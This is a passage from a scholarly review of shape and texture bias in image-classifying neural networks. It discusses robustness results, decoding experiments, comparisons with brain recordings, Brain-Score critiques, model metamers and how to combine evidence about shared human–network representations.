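*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a seemingly contrary result, that training with object silhouettes raised both shape bias and accuracy on unfamiliar images. But those images were the 17 sets in the model-vs-human benchmark, which include silhouettes, edge drawings, sketches and the conflict images themselves. On these sets, answering by shape counts as success. The same problem affects Hermann and colleagues' gains on sketches and stylised images. Such tests show that a network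 has become better at using shape, but give little evidence about whether this protects it from fog or camera noise.

Kihara and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on what the damage destroys. They used recordings from event cameras, which register only changes in brightness and so pick up edges far more reliably than plain surfaces. They trained one network to classify these recordings, then trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while also training it to match the first network's outputs. The ResNet-34's shape bias rose substantially, but its accuracy on clear photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

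The ResNet-34 coped better than an ordinary one with fine-grained noise and loss of colour, and it kept a larger share of its accuracy under heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture. But it kept a smaller share when images broke up into large visible pixels, which disrupts edges. A network that shifts from relying on texture to relying on edges becomes less vulnerable to damaged textures but more vulnerable to damaged edges.

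The best recent evidence for a link between shape bias and robustness comes from Lu's diet, which improved both. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, the intermediate version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. It also resisted small adversarial changes better, getting 39% correct in one test against the ordinary network's 11%. The contrast step accounted for most of the improvement in both cases.

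That could mean that shape preference produces robustness, or that removing weak patterns from the training images produces both. The stylised network favours the second explanation. Its shape bias of 81% is almost the same as the 83% from the diet, yet it has nothing like the same resistance to blur. (The two groups used different training photographs and different tests of damage, so the comparison is only rough.)

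### Texture and mistakes on real photographs

A preference for texture could still cause errors on ordinary photographs, even if raising shape bias does not reliably reduce them. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) examined ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence. ResNet-50 labels several of them "honeycomb", and these photographs share a honeycomb-like pattern.

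Hoak and colleagues showed a network thousands of images of pure texture and recorded which objects it named for each kind of texture. To identify the texture in a photograph, they compared the network's answer for the photograph with its typical answers for the textures and picked the closest match. Using this method, they found that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A contain a texture that the network does not mainly associate with the correct label. They take this as strong evidence that misleading textures cause the network's errors.

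The method makes that result almost inevitable, because it identifies the texture from the network's own answer. If a network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb for any reason, its answer will resemble its answer to honeycomb textures, and the method will report a honeycomb texture. When ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs, their choices matched the method's 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The method therefore has some validity, but it is wrong too often to support a figure of 90%. Having people label the textures in ImageNet-A without seeing the network's answers would remove the circularity.

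## What matching human choices shows about shared representations

A network's answers depend on both its internal activity and the readout that turns that activity into an answer, so answers alone do not show whether it represents objects as people do. The strongest version of the developmental training by Lu and colleagues gives a network a shape bias of 90%, close to the human 96%, but this does not establish that the network represents objects much as people do. Nor does an ordinary ResNet-50 necessarily represent objects differently because it names the texture where people name the shape.

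### Three systems with two signals

A toy model shows why the readout matters. Suppose a system can answer only "cat" or "elephant" and has two internal signals, $s$ for shape and $t$ for texture. A positive signal favours "cat" and a negative one favours "elephant". The readout gives each signal a weight and adds them up:

$$\text{total} = w_s s + w_t t$$

The system answers "cat" if the total is positive and "elephant" otherwise. For the cat with elephant skin, the shape signal is positive and the texture signal is negative. Both vary randomly from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives three systems' average signals for such images.

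| System | Shape signal | Texture signal | Shape weight | Texture weight | Average total | "Cat" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 4% |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 96% |
| C | 0.85 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 96% |

Systems A and B have the same representation, but swapping the two weights raises the shape bias from 4% to 96%. Two systems can therefore give very different answers even when their signals are the same. Ordinary photographs of cats would not reveal the change, because both signals are positive for those images and both systems almost always answer correctly.

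Systems B and C have the same shape bias but different representations. B represents the elephant-skin texture clearly but gives it little weight, whereas C hardly represents it. A new readout trained to name the texture would be right more than 99% of the time using B's representation and only 63% using C's, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Shape information in networks that answer by texture

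Real networks can resemble system A. Hermann and colleagues trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with centre crops, then froze them. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of the 2019 conflict images from activity in the last convolutional layers, a method called decoding. The table compares the labels the networks gave the images with what the classifiers could decode.

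| Network | Shape named | Shape decoded | Texture named | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 66.2% | 41.1% | 80.9% |

Guessing would give 6.25%. AlexNet is the more surprising case because it names the texture more often, even though its activity predicts the shape more accurately.

Some of the gap between naming and decoding comes from advantages the new classifiers had, rather than from information that the networks leave unused. The classifiers were trained on conflict images and had only 16 categories to choose from, which also improved their accuracy on texture. Hermann and colleagues reported the highest accuracy each classifier reached during training, which probably inflates the figures a little.

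ResNet-50 also doesn't fit the toy model perfectly. It averages each feature map over all positions after its last convolutional layer, and its readout receives only the averages. Shape was harder to decode after this step, perhaps because averaging discards each feature's position. New readout weights alone would therefore recover less than the 66.2% in the table. In AlexNet, shape accuracy fell across the classifier layers. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the final stages of both networks remove shape information, so the texture preference comes partly from what reaches the readout and partly from how the readout uses it.

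Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, also looked for shape information inside CNNs. They found that networks learn most of it within the first few passes through the training data and encode it largely in the last few layers. However, a network could encode an object's shape without encoding which category each pixel belonged to.

Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, compared a larger set of architectures. Networks with more units that represented shape had fewer that represented texture, which the researchers take as evidence that the two compete. This evidence is weaker if the counting method divides a fixed number of units between the two properties, because a higher count for one then leaves fewer for the other even without competition during learning.

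### What decoding can establish

A network may not use, or even have learned, the information that a classifier can decode from it. Hermann and Lampinen could partly decode shape, texture and colour from untrained networks. Random filters preserve much of the information in an image, and a trained classifier can decode it.

An untrained network is a useful baseline. If shape is easier to decode after training than before, the network has probably learned something about shape. If it is equally easy, the information may have survived from the input. Hermann and Lampinen found that training strengthened the representation of properties that predicted the labels and partly suppressed the others.

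"Shape" is as ambiguous here as in the naming test. A classifier that correctly labels the cat's shape could rely on an ear, because local contours also predict the label. One could check for this by training the classifier on intact objects and testing it on objects with rearranged parts, as in the anagram experiments.

Failure to decode something is also hard to interpret. Suppose two units are both active or both inactive for cats, and either one, but not both, is active for elephants. Together the units distinguish the two animals perfectly, but a linear classifier using only these units can't. A more flexible classifier could, although a very flexible one might do most of the recognition itself.

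### Texture-like activity in the human brain

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared people's responses to photographs of objects and to synthesised images that kept the photographs' complex features but scrambled their arrangement. People could easily pick out the real object from among its scrambled versions. If answers were a reliable guide to representations, people's visual cortex should also respond very differently to the real object and the scrambled versions.

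Jagadeesh and Gardner also used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, to record activity in category-selective brain regions. These regions respond more to some kinds of things, such as faces, than to others. They then built simulated observers that used only this activity. These observers failed to identify the real object, as did observers based on ImageNet-trained CNNs.

Noise in the recordings probably doesn't explain this, because the same simulated observers could predict how well people sorted images into categories. The activity seems to contain information about which features an image has but very little about how they fit together, which is why Jagadeesh and Gardner call it texture-like.

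The brain activity still contained some information about arrangement. When the researchers weighted the activity separately for each image, the result became more selective for the natural arrangement. They suggest that these regions supply features that later processing can combine in different ways for different tasks. In his thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), Jagadeesh argues that attention is needed to turn these features into a form that better supports object perception.

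This is close to the relation between systems A and B, which have the same signals but different readouts. The evidence is limited, though, because functional MRI pools the activity of many neurons, so a finer pattern that encodes arrangement could average out. Choosing separate weights for every image also gives the readout a lot of freedom, and the brain may not do anything similar.

Recordings from individual neurons avoid the first problem, and in macaques they support the same conclusion. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* found that grouping by texture in the inferior temporal cortex was about as strong as in networks. The researchers suggest that the brain may produce its preference for shape at a later stage.

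*Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds* describes experiments in which a neuron's responses guided an image generator. The researchers compared a generator that emphasises textures with one that emphasises objects. Neurons in two earlier visual areas, V1 and V4, fitted the texture generator better. Many neurons in the back part of the inferior temporal cortex responded equally well to images from both, apparently because the images shared small local patterns. The fit with objects emerged later in the response, which is consistent with evidence from Kar and colleagues that recognition sometimes depends on later activity.

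Jagadeesh and Gardner's results show that an observer can strongly prefer shape while a major stage of its visual system is fairly insensitive to how features are arranged. A texture preference in a network's answers is therefore weak evidence that its representation differs from the one in that part of the human brain. None of this shows that human and CNN representations are the same. Jagadeesh and Gardner use "texture-like" to cover a jumble of eyes, paws and fur, and many of those features would count as local shape in other studies.

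### Does predicting brain activity help?

Researchers can also compare representations without using choices. They show the same images to a network and to a person or monkey, then fit a regression that predicts the brain's responses from the network's activity. A good model should predict responses to images not used to fit the regression. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks largely in this way for several areas of the visual system.

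A high Brain-Score does not guarantee human-like choices. Of the three brain-inspired networks that Hermann and colleagues tested, CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score, yet it named the texture in 51.9% of the conflict images and the shape in 13.3%. Texture-like activity in the brain might explain this combination, or the benchmark may not show which features produce the good predictions.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) make the second argument in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They point out that the usual collections of images don't isolate which features produce a good prediction, so a network may predict brain activity well while having little in common with biological vision. They add that networks explain almost none of the findings from psychological experiments. They want researchers to judge models by experiments that vary one factor at a time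 to test a hypothesis.

For example, imagine a brain area that responds only to shape and a network that responds only to texture. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so suppose the two signals have a correlation of 0.9. A regression from the network to the brain area would then explain $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance, although the two share no features. If the images combined shapes and textures at random, the correlation would disappear and the same regression would explain none of the variance.

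*Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) presents the opposing case, that brains and networks arrive at similar representations because they process the same world. It cites evidence that different people's brains respond similarly to the same natural stimuli, and that successive layers of a network correspond to successive stages of the visual system. The agreement between people is good evidence of shared organisation among people, who have the same kind of brain. But similar results for people and networks on natural images could also arise because different cues occur together in those images.

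The prediction scores also separate networks poorly, so a high score can't show which network is most like a brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that every architecture it tested predicted human visual areas equally well once the researchers had trained the networks and fitted them to the brain data. Fitting gives more weight to the parts of a network that help predict a given area. The researchers suggest that the properties these networks share, such as many layers of local filters, matter more than their differences.

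Texture may account for some of these predictions. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they watched a rapid series of photographs, textures synthesised from them, and objects cut out from their backgrounds. They tried to predict the responses from the activity of four CNNs and a vision transformer.

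When people saw the original photographs, network activity for the same photographs predicted their brain activity only slightly better than network activity for the synthesised textures did. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely because both are sensitive to texture. But the synthesis matched only the first layer of VGG-19, whose filters each cover 3×3 pixels, so the textures preserve little more than colours and tiny edges, not larger patterns such as an elephant's wrinkles. Each picture also appeared for only 100 ms, and people had no task. The result may be better evidence of how strongly scalp recordings reflect simple image properties than of how people recognise objects.

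### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

The journal published many replies alongside the article. In one, Golan, Taylor and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so researchers can reject a network that fails an experiment and build another. They also pointed out that networks perform visual tasks and make predictions for any image, which most psychological theories do not.

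DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues objected that Bowers and colleagues criticised the leading models without offering an alternative. They defended shared benchmarks and said they planned to add more comparisons with people to Brain-Score. A third reply, by Katherine Hermann and three co-authors, argued that a fair test requires networks trained on tasks more like those people face.

Work with cue-conflict images partly supports the first and third replies. ResNet-50's preference for texture looked like a basic difference from human vision, but training the same architecture differently has removed much of it. Rejecting all CNNs because of that failure would have been a mistake.

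The replies do less to answer the objection about prediction scores. Even with a better network, researchers still need a test that can distinguish it from a network that uses different features, and a larger set of ordinary photographs doesn't provide that test. Adding controlled experiments to a benchmark would help if researchers report each result separately. If they average the results into one score, good predictions of responses to photographs could offset a network's failure on the cue conflicts.

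### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A cue conflict tests only the cues that researchers thought to include. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a more open-ended test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in an observer. For example, two different mixtures of light can look the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity at some stage of a network as a photograph does.

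The procedure starts from random noise, as in style transfer, but matches the activity itself instead of texture statistics. The researchers then ask people what the resulting image shows.

If two images produce the same activations at one stage of a feedforward network, they also produce the same final answer. If an image matches a photograph of a cat in this way, and the network discards only information that people also ignore, people should see a cat too.

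Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the network's activity for the two images was far more similar than for random pairs of images. People classified the images much as in the original cue-conflict experiment.

The researchers asked 22 people to recognise metamers from five standard networks, and 21 people to recognise metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. Metamers from the early stages were easy to recognise. Those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing, while the networks still recognised them as well as the original photographs. At the time of the experiment, four of the five standard networks ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses.

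### The same shape bias with different metamers

Feather and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on stylised images. These networks' metamers were just as hard for people to recognise as those of ordinary networks. Stylised training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 81% in earlier work, so a network can give mostly human-like answers to conflict images and still respond to an image that looks like noise to people as it does to a picture of a cat.

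Adversarial training, by contrast, made the late-stage metamers significantly more recognisable in every network that received it, though they remained harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Kim and colleagues found a shape bias of 74% in one heavily trained adversarial ResNet-50, not far from the 81% for stylised training. The two research groups may have used different copies of these networks, but the comparison suggests that real networks, like systems B and C, can score similarly on the conflict images while ignoring different changes.

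It isn't clear why adversarial training helps. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Recognisability was also not significantly related to Brain-Score results in any of the four visual areas examined, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. The images that confused people most also tended to confuse other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network rather than a general difference between people and machines.

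Each person may also have metamers peculiar to them. Feather and colleagues can't rule this out, because generating them would require access to every signal in the person's brain. But they argue that recognition need not involve such peculiarities, since changes to training and architecture made networks' metamers more recognisable. *MAME* proposes using people's own judgments to guide a search for human metamers, which could eventually allow a comparison in both directions.

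A more basic objection is that nobody encounters these noise-like images outside a laboratory. Two systems might represent every ordinary cat in the same way and differ only on strange inputs. That similarity would be enough for many practical purposes, but it wouldn't show that the systems represent objects by the same features, since the features determine how a system responds to new images.

Passing the test would prove little by itself. A network that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, because only the original photograph could match its activity, but it would recognise nothing. Failing the test doesn't show that the brain lacks the network's representation either, because the brain may have that representation along with others that distinguish the noise from the cat.

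### Combining several kinds of evidence

One match with human choices is weak evidence because many kinds of system could produce it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more precise:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{match if representations are shared})}{P(\text{match if they are not})}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a network shares a particular human representation. If it does, it has a 90% chance of matching people on a given test, and if it doesn't, a 45% chance. A match is therefore twice as likely if the network shares the representation, so one match raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Four independent matches would raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%.

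The tests have to differ enough that a network can't pass them all with the same shortcut. Three sets of stylised images made from the same photographs would add little to one another. Filled silhouettes, visual anagrams and objects with reversed shading would add more, because a network that relied on small contours might pass the silhouette test but fail the anagram test.

A high shape bias is weaker evidence of a shared representation if researchers trained or selected the network for it. If they would have kept adjusting the network until its shape bias was high, that result is almost equally likely whether or not the representation is shared. Lu and colleagues chose their training settings partly by shape bias, so their networks' ability to recognise shapes hidden in scenes is better evidence of a change in representation than their 90% shape bias.

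Agreement on individual images is a stricter test than agreement on a total, as the error consistency of the network trained on stylised images shows. Researchers could make the test stricter still by fading the elephant skin in steps and finding the point at which each observer's answer changes from "elephant" to "cat". If people and a network switched at similar points across hundreds of images, the match would be harder to attribute to a convenient choice of readout weights.

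Even then, the evidence would be about behaviour, and the most direct way to test what causes that behaviour is to intervene on internal activity. In a network, one could use decoding to find the pattern of activity that distinguishes cat shapes from elephant shapes, change only that pattern, and see whether the answer changes. Changing a random pattern by the same amount would be a control. If the answer depended only on the decoded shape pattern, one could check whether that pattern remains when the shape is rotated and disappears when its parts are rearranged. Doshi and colleagues intervened more crudely by restricting the exchange of information between patches in DINOv2.

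Researchers could run similar experiments in monkeys, stimulating or silencing groups of neurons while the animal classifies conflict images. If the intervention shifted the monkey's choices on the same images as the matching intervention in the network, the monkey and the network would share more than their inputs and answers. Researchers have much less control over neural activity in people, so this part of the inference will probably depend on monkeys for some time. That is a drawback, because the two macaques tested on the 2019 images did not prefer shape as consistently as people do.
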